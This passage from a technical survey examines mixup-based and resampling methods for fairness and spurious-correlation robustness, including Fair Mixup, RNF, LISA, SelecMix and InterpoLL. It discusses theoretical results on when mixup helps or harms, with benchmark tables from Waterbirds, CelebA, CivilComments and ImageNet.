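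When one group had ten times as many examples as the other, Fair Mixup reduced the demographic parity gap with little loss of accuracy, though Navarro and colleagues' own method reduced it more. When positive examples were scarce, especially in one group, the gap was similar with and without the penalty. In the last scenario, one combination of label and group had 10 examples and the other three had 200 each. They also made the label and the group shift the features in similar directions. Fair Mixup had a smaller gap than their method, but accuracy dropped. This scenario is the most like a spurious correlation, and the drop is consistent with the proofs, in which the penalty suppresses useful features that point in the same direction as the group difference. Their one test on real data used random forests, which have no gradient for Fair Mixup to penalise.

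Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did a more recent re-run in a privacy study, *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*. They needed pairs of biased and fairer models to attack, and made the fairer ones with mixing operations from both Fair Mixup and RNF. They trained a six-layer network on three face datasets. The training data had a 9:1 imbalance in the sensitive attribute, and the test data was balanced.

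For recognising smiles in CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the equalized odds difference fell from 21.7 to 5.6 percentage points and accuracy rose from 87.6% to 90.5%. Both measures improved in all seven combinations of dataset, label and attribute. The gain in accuracy depended on how imbalanced the training data was. When 95% of the training examples came from the majority, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 89.3%, but at 70% it fell slightly, from 92.0% to 91.4%.

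These results are much better than those on the census data, and the balanced test set makes them more informative about robustness. But they don't show that a path penalty produced them. Tian and colleagues report one set of results for the two methods together and don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the sampling. They followed the original implementations, and Fair Mixup's includes balanced batches. Balancing alone might raise accuracy on a balanced test set, and raise it most when the training data is very unbalanced, which is the pattern they found. They also chose fairer models that kept relatively high accuracy, so the figures may not be typical.

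It is also unclear whether the imbalance created a spurious correlation. Tian and colleagues give an example with 90% men and 10% women, and equal numbers of smiling and non-smiling faces. If the share of men was the same in both sets of faces, gender did not help to predict a smile, so the experiment tested how well the methods handle a rare group.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares 14 training methods on CelebA, including plain mixup, resampling and a gap penalty, but omits the path penalties Fair Mixup and RNF. The gap penalty raised the equalized odds score, where higher is fairer, from 81.9 with standard training to 93.9, and plain mixup raised it to 87.1. The lowest group accuracy fell from 83.8% with standard training to 83.2% with the gap penalty and 82.7% with plain mixup.

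## Mixing selected pairs, and the test that leaves out the mixing

Mixup between examples with the same label flattens a model's output between two groups, much as a path penalty does. If the two examples also differ in the sensitive attribute, mixing them discourages the model from using that attribute. Methods that choose pairs this way are commonly called selective mixup, and from 2021 onwards their developers reported large gains in worst-group accuracy.

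If one example in every pair must come from a rare group, training also draws that group far more often. This resampling can raise worst-group accuracy even without mixing.

### LISA's two rules for choosing pairs

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, introduced LISA, the best-known method of this kind. It uses two pairing rules:

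- **Same label, different attribute.** A waterbird on water goes with a waterbird on land. The label of the blend is "waterbird" at every mixing weight, while the background changes from water to land, so the background is no help in predicting the label.
- **Same attribute, different label.** A waterbird on water goes with a landbird on water. The background is water throughout, and the target moves from one label to the other as one bird replaces the other, so only the birds can explain the change.

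One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and a mixing weight λ.
2. Choose one of the two rules at random for the whole batch.
3. For each example, draw a partner that satisfies the rule from the whole training set.
4. Blend each pair and its labels as in ordinary mixup, and train on the blends with the usual loss.

Unlike RNF, LISA draws partners from the whole training set, so a partner from a rare group is always available. Yao and colleagues used both rules equally often for datasets with two attribute values. For CivilComments, which has eight identities, they used only the same-label rule. They blended the representations of text, and for some image datasets they used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another instead of averaging the pixels.

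### Why plain mixup leaves a linear model unchanged

Yao and colleagues also worked out why plain mixup does not remove a spurious correlation, at least in linear regression. The least-squares slope depends on how the features vary among themselves and together with the label:

slope = cov(x)⁻¹ · cov(x, y)

Plain mixup replaces x with λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y with λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂. The two examples are independent random draws, so x₁ does not vary together with y₂, nor x₂ with y₁. Only the terms within each example remain:

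cov(x̃, ỹ) = c · cov(x, y), where c is the average of λ² + (1 − λ)²

The same steps give cov(x̃) = c · cov(x). The factor c cancels in the slope, so the regression line is the same as without mixup.

In the example of the twelve invented bird pictures, let y be 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, and let the only feature be the background a, which is 1 for water and 0 for land. Both y and a average 1/2, and four of the twelve pictures show a waterbird on water, so cov(a, y) = 4/12 − 1/4 = 1/12. The variance of a is 1/4, so the slope is 1/3. If every mixing weight is equally likely, plain mixup multiplies both the covariance and the variance by c = 2/3. They fall to 1/18 and 1/6, and the slope is still 1/3.

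Either of LISA's rules brings the slope to zero by removing the covariance between label and background. The same-label rule makes the background average 1/2 for both kinds of bird, and the same-background rule makes the label average 1/2 on both backgrounds.

Yao and colleagues extended this to many features, assuming the labels differ by the same amount on each background. They proved that, with enough data and a strong enough spurious correlation, LISA has a lower worst-group error than standard training or plain mixup. The proof relies on the covariance between features and label, which under LISA depends only on how the labels differ within one background.

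But this covariance does not require blending. For the same-label rule, the formula holds for any mixing weight that averages 1/2, including one that is always either 0 or 1 and so picks one of the two pictures. If we put both members of every same-label pair into the training set unblended, half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds are on water, and the slope is again zero. The derivation therefore explains why the choice of pairs matters, but gives little reason to mix them.

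### How much LISA gained

The table gives worst-group accuracies from Yao and colleagues, in per cent, averaged over three runs. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in red or green. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and in training the colour matches the label 80% of the time. Upweighting gives examples from small groups more weight in the loss, which has much the same effect as drawing them more often. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed along with the Waterbirds dataset, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

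| Training method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Plain mixup | 3.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Upweighting | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Plain mixup with upweighting | 71.8 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| GroupDRO | 68.6 | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

LISA had the best result on three of the four datasets and came close to GroupDRO on Waterbirds. But upweighting alone achieved 80% to 95% of LISA's gain over standard training, and on Colored MNIST and CelebA, plain mixup with upweighting came within two points of LISA. Blending selected pairs might therefore account for a few points of LISA's gain over standard training, but not the full 25 or 40.

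Yao and colleagues argued that LISA works by removing spurious correlations and not merely by adding varied data. As evidence, they repeated the comparison with the same number of training examples in every group. On Waterbirds, standard training then scored 88.1%, plain mixup 88.2% and LISA 87.1%. On CelebA, the figures were 86.1%, 88.9% and 87.2%. LISA's large advantage disappeared, which fits their account. It fits equally well with the explanation that LISA mainly works by balancing the groups, since these groups were already balanced.

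Better evidence for mixing comes from three image datasets where the test data has a new source, such as a new hospital. Yao and colleagues paired examples with the same label and ignored their source. Choosing a random partner with the same label leaves the frequency of every group unchanged, so resampling cannot explain an improvement. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 77.1% on Camelyon17 (tissue slides), from 32.3% to 35.5% on FMoW (satellite images, worst region) and from 29.9% to 31.9% on RxRx1 (images of cells). The Camelyon17 gain is uncertain because results varied by more than six points between runs. These datasets also have little or no correlation between source and label, so the gains show better performance on unfamiliar data, not the removal of a spurious feature.

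### Choosing pairs without attribute labels

LISA needs the attribute of every training example. Two other methods guess which examples go against the spurious correlation.

*SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to pick the pairs. The network's loss pulls together the representations of examples with the same label, with extra weight on pairs that are already close. Like RNF's deliberately biased model, this network tends to learn the easiest features, and Hwang and colleagues assume these are the spurious ones. For each example in a batch, SelecMix then uses the network to pick either the least similar example with the same label or the most similar one with a different label. A waterbird on water would ideally be paired with a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

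Most examples follow the spurious correlation, so the chosen partner is probably an exception to it. SelecMix therefore gives the partner at least half the weight in the blend and uses only the partner's label. One test used face photographs with age as the label and gender as the attribute, and only 0.5% of the training examples went against the correlation. Accuracy was 56.2% with standard training, 65.6% with a method that upweights the apparent exceptions, and 71.6% with SelecMix.

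The guesses seem good enough for this purpose. When Hwang and colleagues replaced them with the true attribute labels, accuracy was almost the same (43.4% with true labels, 43.7% with guesses). They also acknowledge that SelecMix implicitly upweights the exceptions because it chooses them as partners so often.

In *Just Mix Once*, Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues used a simpler signal, taking the minority to be the examples that a briefly trained network still misclassified. In a second round of training, they blended each minority example with a majority example of the same label. Just Train Twice (JTT), an earlier method, finds the minority in the same way but samples those examples more often instead of blending them.

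Comparing these two methods comes close to testing mixing against resampling, because Giannone and colleagues gave both the same minority examples. Worst-group accuracy was 87.5% with mixing and 86.7% with oversampling on Waterbirds, and 83.3% and 81.1% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, it was 72.5% and 72.6%. Mixing led by much more when both methods used the true minority labels, 85.6% to 57.2% on CelebA. But Giannone and colleagues expected this, because JTT can oversample a correctly identified minority far too much. The mixed pairs and the oversampled data also contained the groups in different proportions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

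Han and Zou also compared mixing with resampling on guessed groups. When their own method guessed the groups, LISA-style mixing had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA, compared with 84.1% and 87.2% for resampling, which draws small groups more often. When the groups came from the cruder guesses of a model with standard training, resampling did better, at 83.8% and 81.5% against 82.1% and 80.6% for mixing.

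They suggest that mixing is less affected by certain wrong guesses. Their method sometimes classed short-haired blond women as men. Drawing these women more often would add to a group that is already large, but blending them with long-haired women still weakens the link between blond hair and a typically female appearance. This advantage is plausible, but here too the two methods used the groups in different proportions.

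### InterpoLL: adding minority features to majority text

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, applied the idea to language models. Their method, InterpoLL, first trains a very small model and counts the examples it gets wrong as the minority. For every majority example in a batch, it then picks a random minority example with the same label and blends the two representations:

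z = (1 − λ) · g(majority example) + λ · g(minority example)

The mixing weight λ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always has the larger weight. Minority examples stay unmixed. Mixing doesn't change the label, and training updates both the encoder g and the classification head.

Korakakis and colleagues tested this on six English datasets, mainly with BERT-base, a language model from 2018. Three of the datasets contain pairs of texts. The model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI, whether evidence supports a claim in FEVER, and whether two questions mean the same thing in QQP. In MNLI's training data, one sentence usually follows from the other when the two share many words, so a separate test set contains pairs where shared words are misleading. The other three datasets are collections of tweets, online comments and product reviews.

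The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, on the tests where the shortcut fails or on the minority group. It leaves out the product reviews, which use a different measure.

| Training method | MNLI | FEVER | QQP | Abusive tweets | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.4 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 35.6 | 63.5 |
| RNF | 69.9 | 61.4 | 52.2 | 54.9 | 67.1 |
| JTT | 71.8 | 62.3 | 52.5 | 55.6 | 69.9 |
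| GroupDRO | 72.5 | 64.1 | 52.9 | 57.3 | 69.5 |
| InterpoLL | 75.6 | 68.7 | 56.9 | 61.2 | 73.9 |

InterpoLL beat every other method in all five columns. Its accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell only slightly, by 0.3 points on MNLI, 0.6 on FEVER and 0.4 on QQP.

These figures also include a rare independent test of RNF. RNF clearly improved on standard training, but JTT, which only draws some examples more often, did slightly better on every dataset. Several of the differences are within the variation between runs, and Korakakis and colleagues list JTT, but not RNF, as needing prior group information. Their version of RNF may also differ from the original, because shortcuts were easier to detect in its representations than in those from standard training. This should not happen if the encoder is frozen and the probe reads its output.

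InterpoLL improved results on more than one architecture. Korakakis and colleagues used it to train eight larger models with 340 million to 3 billion parameters, including versions of BERT, T5 and GPT-2. Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose by 5.4 to 6.7 points. These models date from 2018 to 2020 and are very small by 2026 standards.

They also varied the parts of the method:

- **Mixing weight.** Drawing λ from the whole range between 0 and 1 reduced accuracy, as did two other distributions.
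- **Choice of partner.** Partners with a different label worked less well than partners with the same label.
- **Direction.** Blending majority features into minority examples, instead of the reverse, raised accuracy on the majority but lowered it on the minority.
- **Guessing model.** The choice of model for finding the minority made little difference. Using the main model's own early mistakes gave 75.3% on the misleading MNLI pairs, compared with 75.6% for the full method.
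- **Layer.** Blending in the upper layers worked best, but every layer they tried beat standard training.

In a further test, they planted a shortcut by adding prefixes that often named the correct label to the MNLI sentences. When the prefix gave the true label with probability 0.2 and a random one otherwise, standard training and InterpoLL both reached about 80% accuracy on test sentences with random prefixes. At a probability of 0.8, accuracy fell to 55.9% with standard training and to 72.9% with InterpoLL.

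None of these variants trained on the same pairs without blending them. The nearest comparison is with JTT, which chooses and weights its examples differently. InterpoLL's lead over other methods is therefore evidence that the whole procedure works, but it doesn't show how much of it comes from the blending.

### Broader comparisons of mixup and LISA

Korakakis and colleagues also ran plain mixup and LISA on three of their six datasets, with BERT-base. On the misleading MNLI pairs, accuracy was 69.3% with plain mixup and 72.2% with LISA. On CivilComments, it was 66.9% with plain mixup and 70.7% with LISA. LISA's advantage over standard training on CivilComments was 7.2 points, less than half of the 16.6 that Yao and colleagues had reported. The advantage was smaller mainly because standard training reached 63.5% here, compared with 56.0% in Yao and colleagues' experiments, which used a smaller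 language model. LISA finished about one point ahead of JTT and GroupDRO.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the largest benchmark of such methods, compares 20 training methods, including plain mixup and LISA, on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, using more than 10,000 trained models. Existing methods improved worst-group accuracy only for certain types of shift between training and test data. On CivilComments, plain mixup and LISA both reached 66.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 63.2% for standard training and 69.5% for GroupDRO.

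LISA and plain mixup have identical results on that dataset in every measure, including worst-group accuracy. Two different methods are unlikely to match so exactly by chance. Perhaps the program had no attribute labels for choosing pairs, or someone copied a row by mistake. In either case, the score is not good evidence about LISA.

The benchmark also classifies the datasets by what makes them difficult. Waterbirds has a spurious correlation, and some backgrounds and bird types are more common than others. For CivilComments, Yang and colleagues list imbalances in identities and labels, but no spurious correlation. A method may therefore improve results on CivilComments by sampling rare kinds of comment more often, even if the model relies on identity terms as much as before.

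### Selecting pairs changes what the model sees

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, set out to separate the two effects. Suppose each pair starts with a random training picture and a pairing rule determines its partner. The partners can have a very different make-up from the original dataset. For Waterbirds, the rules lead to these shares of each group among all the pictures in the pairs, in per cent:

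| How training draws pictures | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 73.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| Same label, different background | 38.4 | 38.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Same background, different label | 37.1 | 12.9 | 37.1 | 12.9 |
| Equal groups | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

With the same-background rule, the model sees waterbirds on land about 30 times as often as before. Each background then has as many waterbirds as landbirds, so the background no longer helps to predict the label, and the two kinds of bird are equally common overall. The same-label rule also removes the link between background and label, but landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

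Teney and colleagues proved a more general version for pairs with different labels. With two labels, each pair contains one of each, so the labels become exactly balanced. With more labels, the mixture becomes more even than the original data, unless the data was already even. Suppose three labels have shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, and each example's partner is equally likely to have either of the other two labels. The partners then have shares of 10%, 45% and 45%, so the examples and partners together have shares of 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%.

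When pairs only need to share a label, with no rule about attributes, the partners have the same make-up as the dataset, so any benefit of same-label mixup must come from the mixing itself.

### Training on the same pairs without blending them

Teney and colleagues measured the effect of selection alone by choosing pairs exactly as selective mixup does but putting both members into the batch unblended. They then dropped half the examples at random to keep the batch at its usual size. This control differs from standard training only in its sampling and from selective mixup only in its lack of blending, so comparing it with each method separates the two effects. Earlier studies of selective mixup had not included it.

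They compared all the pairing rules, with and without blending, on five datasets where selective mixup had previously produced gains. They trained each model with nine random seeds and re-ran every baseline, because published results for supposedly identical methods differed considerably. They presented the results as bar charts.

On Waterbirds, plain mixup did worse than standard training, while drawing the four groups equally often gave a very large improvement. The best form of selective mixup, which used the same-background rule, only matched this resampling. The pairing rules also ranked in much the same order with and without blending. Teney and colleagues concluded that resampling explains all of the success of the best selective mixup on this dataset.

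On CivilComments, selective mixup clearly worked best with pairs that had the same identity but different labels. These pairs worked even better without blending. No variant beat simple resampling with equal shares of every combination of identity and label.

**Yearbook** contains school portraits from several decades. The model learns to classify older portraits as male or female and is tested on newer ones. Plain mixup was slightly harmful, while resampling to equal numbers of men and women helped. Blending portraits with the same label was also significantly better than standard training. This rule does not change the sampling, so the mixing itself helped here. Combining equal sampling with same-label mixing gave the best result, so the two effects seem to complement each other.

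**Preprint titles.** The model sorts research paper titles into 172 subjects, again with later papers in the test set. Selective mixup worked well with every pairing rule. Training on the same pairs without blending them also beat standard training, as did plain mixup, which doesn't select pairs. The total gain appeared to be the sum of these two effects. Drawing all subjects equally often did very badly because the subjects in the test set were far from evenly distributed.

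**Hospital readmission.** The model predicts from hospital records whether a patient will return within 15 days. The more common outcome made up 78.2% of the training data but 66.5% of the test data. Resampling to equal labels helped, as did pairing examples with different labels, which also balances the labels. Plain mixup added a little. When Teney and colleagues combined label resampling with random pairs, the more common outcome made up 64.3% of the examples, close to its share in the test data. Blending the pairs then made almost no difference.

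For Waterbirds (bird images) and CivilComments (online comments), these main results come from linear classifiers trained on fixed representations. Linear classifiers might benefit less from mixing than a deep network would, but Teney and colleagues found similar results when they trained the whole network on each dataset, though they used only one random seed for CivilComments.

### When the resampling does harm

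If selective mixup works mainly by balancing the training data, it should fail when the test data is less balanced than the training data. Teney and colleagues tested this by reversing the Yearbook dataset, training on portraits from 1970 to 2010 and testing on those from 1930 to 1970, where the numbers of men and women are more unequal. The methods that had improved performance on the original dataset reduced it on the reversed one.

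This result matters more than another comparison on the original benchmarks would, because it predicts a failure that the usual account of selective mixup does not. If blending simply taught the model to ignore irrelevant features, there would be no obvious reason for the benefit to reverse when the balance of labels does. More even training data happened to help on all five original datasets. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, this follows from the use of worst-group accuracy, in which a group with 1% of the examples counts as much as one with 73%.

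The choice of datasets is both a limitation and part of the finding. Teney and colleagues used only datasets where selective mixup had already worked, and they reversed only one of them. In practice, nobody knows in advance how the balance of groups will change. Whoever trains the model has to decide which groups should count equally, and that decision is the same whether the method blends examples or only resamples them.

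### Applying the control to penalties

Teney and colleagues tested only the basic form of selective mixup, which trains on labelled blends with the usual loss. They did not test methods that add a penalty or otherwise change the loss. They expect resampling to play a part in those methods too, but say this needs further study.

For Fair Mixup, the equivalent control is training on balanced batches without the path penalty. Halevy and colleagues ran this control on census data and found that adding the penalty changed their average score very little.

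RNF needs a closer equivalent of the unblended pairs, because it selects examples by LISA's same-label rule and trains the head on their midpoints. Each pair has one member from each group, so both groups contribute equally to each label. A suitable control would retrain the head on the same examples unblended, with the same softened targets but without the smoothing loss. Du and colleagues did not report such a run. Their variant with random groups gives a partial answer, because choosing partners at random within a label leaves the share of each race unchanged. It achieved about two fifths of the full method's fairness gain, so at least that much does not require resampling by race. The rest could come from the more even sampling, from blending across the groups, or from both.

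InterpoLL resamples in a less obvious way. If a tenth of the training examples are in the minority, blending makes each majority example 25% minority features on average, which raises the minority's share of the total weight from 10% to 32.5%. Reversing the direction of the blending, with the same mixing weights, lowers that share to 7.5%. Both explanations therefore predict the drop in minority accuracy after this reversal. Training on unblended examples, with the minority weighted at 32.5% and the majority at 67.5%, would show whether InterpoLL needs the blending.

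## When mixup strengthens a spurious correlation

The covariance argument behind LISA implies that plain mixup leaves a linear regression unchanged. On Waterbirds, however, plain mixup did worse than standard training in two separate sets of experiments. The regression result relies on squared error, but classifiers are usually trained with the logarithmic loss. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, proved that under this loss, mixup can make a linear classifier drop a useful feature and keep a spurious one. They attribute this to the blended labels. Label smoothing can do the same, though it leaves the inputs alone and only replaces labels of 1 and 0 with values such as 0.95 and 0.05.

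### A faint tint and a varied bird

Chidambaram and Ge divide the features into two kinds. A low-variance feature is nearly the same in every example with a given label, like a fixed background. A high-variance feature changes from example to example, like an object that differs in shape, size and pose.

Their two-dimensional example has one feature of each kind. For positive examples, the first feature is spread evenly between 1 and 10, and the second is always 0.1. For negative examples, both have the opposite sign. If the positive examples are waterbirds, we can think of the first feature as the bird and the second as a faint tint in the background. Either feature alone can classify every training example correctly.

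A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and predicts a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the label is exactly 1, a higher score always means a lower loss, so tenfold differences in score between birds do little harm. Weight decay penalises large weights. One unit of weight on the bird moves the score by 1 to 10, but one unit on the tint moves it by only 0.1, so training puts most of the weight on the bird.

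Even without weight decay, gradient descent on such data gradually turns the weights towards the max-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every waterbird a score of at least 1 and every landbird a score of at most −1. Here those weights are about 0.99 for the bird and 0.10 for the tint. Swapping the tints in new pictures would change each score by only 0.02, and every prediction would still be correct.

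With label smoothing to a target of 0.95, the loss is lowest at a score of 2.94 and rises on both sides of it. A weight of 29.4 on the tint gives every waterbird exactly this score, which no weight on the bird can do. A weight of 0.535 on the bird makes the average score 2.94, but the predictions then range from 63% to 99.5%. The best solution therefore uses the tint alone, and it would misclassify every picture if the tints were swapped.

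Mixup creates a similar problem by blending pictures with different labels. All blends of 70% waterbird and 30% landbird have a target of 0.7 and a tint of 0.04, so the tint reveals the mixing proportion exactly. But the bird feature ranges from −2.3 to 6.7 across these same blends, and in some of them it points towards a landbird.

Chidambaram and Ge trained logistic regressions on 500 points from this example. Models trained with label smoothing or mixup relied on the tint far more than those trained with weight decay, and stronger settings increased this reliance. The models still used the bird to some extent, because training on a finite sample for a limited time does not reach the exact minimum.

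### The minimum-variance theorem

The general result covers any number of features. Let w be the weights of the trained model, w_H the part on the high-variance features, and w_L the part on the low-variance ones. For training with weight decay, Chidambaram and Ge assume that the high-variance features separate the labels better. More precisely, for every direction of length 1 among the low-variance features, some direction of length 1 among the high-variance features puts every example further on the correct side. They prove that

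|w_H|² ≥ ½ |w|²

so at least half of the squared length of the weights is on the high-variance features. The max-margin solution has the same property. In the example above, the share is 99%.

For label smoothing and mixup, they drop the assumption about separation and make two others. The low-variance features must differ between the labels on average, and the high-variance features must vary within the labels in every direction. The theorem then states that

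|w_H| ≤ constant · ‖Σ_L‖

Σ_L is the covariance matrix of the low-variance features after reversing the sign of the negative examples, and ‖Σ_L‖ is its norm. As the background becomes more uniform, the weight on the object shrinks to zero, however well the object separates the labels. The result holds for label smoothing of any strength and for mixup with any symmetric distribution of mixing weights, except one that never blends examples.

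The proof rests on the shape of the loss. When the target lies strictly between 0 and 1, the loss curves upwards around the best score, so varying scores cost more than a constant score with the same average:

average loss ≥ loss at the average score + constant · variance of the score

A model that uses only a perfectly uniform background has no variance to add to its loss. For mixup, the proof applies this inequality separately to each mixing weight and pair of labels. The published argument supports a bound proportional to the square root of ‖Σ_L‖. This is weaker than the stated bound, but the weight on the object still vanishes in the limit.

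The theorem gives no value for the constant, so it does not determine how uniform a background has to be. The scenes in Waterbirds come from many different photographs and vary widely, so the theorem does not establish that mixup favours them over the birds. The theorem fits a watermark, a hospital's scanner tag or a studio backdrop better.

### What carries over to networks

For models of any kind, Chidambaram and Ge proved a weaker result:

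mixup loss ≥ lowest possible loss + C · V

Here C is a positive constant, and V is the variance of the model's output among blends with the same two labels and the same mixing weight, averaged over labels and weights. The model can therefore have a low mixup loss only if its output barely varies among such blends. Label smoothing has an equivalent bound on the variance among ordinary examples with the same label.

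This bound doesn't show which feature the network uses to make its output uniform. A network that recognised every bird perfectly would give all waterbirds the same prediction, so its output variance would also be zero. Although the bound doesn't prove it, a fixed background may still be easier to use under mixup, because the mixing proportion is easier to read from two blended colours than from two superimposed birds.

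Uniform outputs can also be an advantage. An earlier version of the paper stressed the harm, while the latest treats the effect as both good and bad. On ordinary image benchmarks without planted correlations, mixup reduced output variance and the number of errors. The table gives averages over five runs of an 18-layer network, always trained with weight decay.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 output variance | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 output variance |
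|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.40% | 0.133 | 31.59% | 0.406 |
| Label smoothing | 7.96% | 0.099 | 28.55% | 0.188 |
| Mixup | 5.90% | 0.059 | 26.83% | 0.143 |

Lower variance does not always mean fewer errors. In a 101-layer network on CIFAR-10, label smoothing reduced the output variance from 0.110 to 0.088, but the error was 6.90%, compared with 6.87% without it. With mixup, the same network's error fell to 5.23%, although the variance just before the last layer was higher on average and fluctuated widely between runs.

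### Planted pixels and tinted digits

To test whether mixup can do harm, Chidambaram and Ge added shortcuts to two image datasets. In the first experiment, they trained logistic regressions to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, or apples from aquarium fish in CIFAR-100. In every training picture, they replaced the red value of the top-left pixel with 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. They left the test pictures unchanged, so the pixel did not help to classify them.

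The second experiment trained a small network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units to recognise handwritten digits. In the training images, each of the ten digits had its own background colour, so dark that it is hard to tell from the others by eye. The test images paired the colours with different digits, which made the background misleading.

In both experiments, they tried 20 strengths of each regulariser: weight decay from 0 to 0.1, label smoothing from 0 to 0.75, and mixup with α from 0 to 8, which covers the values used in practice. They trained five models per setting and plotted the test errors. The error was high at every setting of mixup and label smoothing, and much lower with any amount of weight decay. In the pixel experiment, they compared the weight on the planted pixel with the weights on the other pixels, and confirmed that the mixup and label smoothing models relied on the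 planted one.

These tests somewhat exaggerate the contrast. The ranges for mixup and label smoothing start at zero, which is standard training without weight decay, and the error was also high there. Part of the difference therefore comes from weight decay and not from the absence of mixup. The sweeps varied one regulariser at a time, so they do not show how the models would behave with both mixup and weight decay, which are often combined in practice.

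A test by Chidambaram and Ge on artificial data better isolates mixup's effect. Five features had a small fixed value for each label, and five others varied over a hundredfold range. As they increased mixup or label smoothing from zero, the weights on the varied features quickly fell to almost zero. With weight decay, these weights stayed well above zero at every strength.

The dark colours also favoured weight decay. Chidambaram and Ge note that it succeeds only because the digits are brighter than the background and so separate the classes better. With a bright background, weight decay would probably fail too. Standard training can also fail for other reasons, so avoiding mixup does not guarantee a robust model. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a network whose useful signal depends on a combination of two inputs, while the spurious feature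 is simpler. It proves that the spurious feature eventually suppresses the useful one if the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

### Proofs that mixup learns more features

Two other proofs seem to support the opposite conclusion. One, in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2023), shows that mixup can help a network learn a rare feature that standard training misses.

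In this analysis, an input is a set of patches. One patch contains a feature that identifies the label. In most examples this feature is a common one, such as a brown coat on a cow, but in a small share ρ it is a rare one, such as a black coat. A few other patches contain faint traces of the common features of either class, and the rest are random noise. The model is a two-layer convolutional network with a squared activation function.

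Standard training learns the common features first, because most examples contain them. The rare examples still have a high loss, but the network can memorise the noise in each of them faster than it learns the feature they share. The memorised noise doesn't help on new rare examples, so the prediction depends on the faint traces of common features in them and is wrong about half the time. Zou and colleagues proved that the test error therefore stays above ρ/2.01 throughout training.

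Mixup blends common examples with rare ones, so some patches contain both features. When the network learns the common feature from such a patch, the same update strengthens its response to the rare one. With high probability, the test error then falls to nearly zero at some point in training. The benefit comes early, so mixup can stop partway through. On CIFAR-10, turning mixup off after 125 or 150 of 200 rounds of training gave accuracy at least as good as keeping it on throughout.

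The proof assumes extreme conditions. The number of dimensions must grow faster than n^6, where n is the number of training examples, and the share of rare examples must shrink in proportion to n^(−3/4), which leaves on the order of ten in a training set of 10,000. The proof also uses one fixed mixing weight instead of a random one. But mixup still strengthened the rare feature in a small experiment with 300 examples, 2,000 dimensions and 10% rare examples.

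*Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies data in which each class has two useful features. Every example contains both, in varying proportions that add up to a constant. The paper proves that standard training of a two-layer network can learn only one feature for almost every class, while mixup with all mixing weights set to ½ learns both.

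Low variance explains this result too. Suppose the two features have strengths β and 1 − β, where β varies between 0 and 1. A model that gives both a weight of 1 always outputs 1. A model that gives the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0 outputs a value between 0 and 2. Mixup favours the model whose output varies less, which here is the one that uses both features.

The three proofs differ mainly in what stays constant:

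| Proof | Constant within a label | Varies within a label | What mixup learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and Ge | An unwanted background | The useful object | Only the background |
| Zou and colleagues | A common and a rare useful feature | Noise | Both useful features |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | The sum of two useful features | The share of each | Both useful features |

In each case, mixup favours features that give steady predictions, which helps only if those features are not spurious. The two favourable proofs contain no spurious features, because every feature that identifies a label in training also does so in the test data. If one of the two features in the midpoint proof were a background, the same mathematics would imply that mixup makes the network keep using it.

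The rare examples in Zou and colleagues' model also differ from waterbirds on land in that their faint traces of common features are as likely to indicate the right class as the wrong one. In Waterbirds, the background of a rare picture always strongly indicates the wrong class. The proof does not cover this case, so it gives no reason to expect mixup to help there.

### More than one shortcut

Real pictures can contain several shortcuts at once. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reported a watermark shortcut in ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, probably from the websites of carton factories. Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation picture and measured how existing models' predictions changed. The four models below are all 50-layer networks, and the changes are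 in percentage points.

| Training method | Accuracy without watermark | Change in accuracy with watermark | Change in average predicted probability of "carton" | Change in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | −26.7 | +7.6 | +40 |
| Mixup | 76.1% | −18.6 | +3.4 | +38 |
| CutMix | 78.5% | −14.8 | +1.9 | +22 |
| Pictures with altered textures | 60.1% | −17.3 | +4.9 | +52 |

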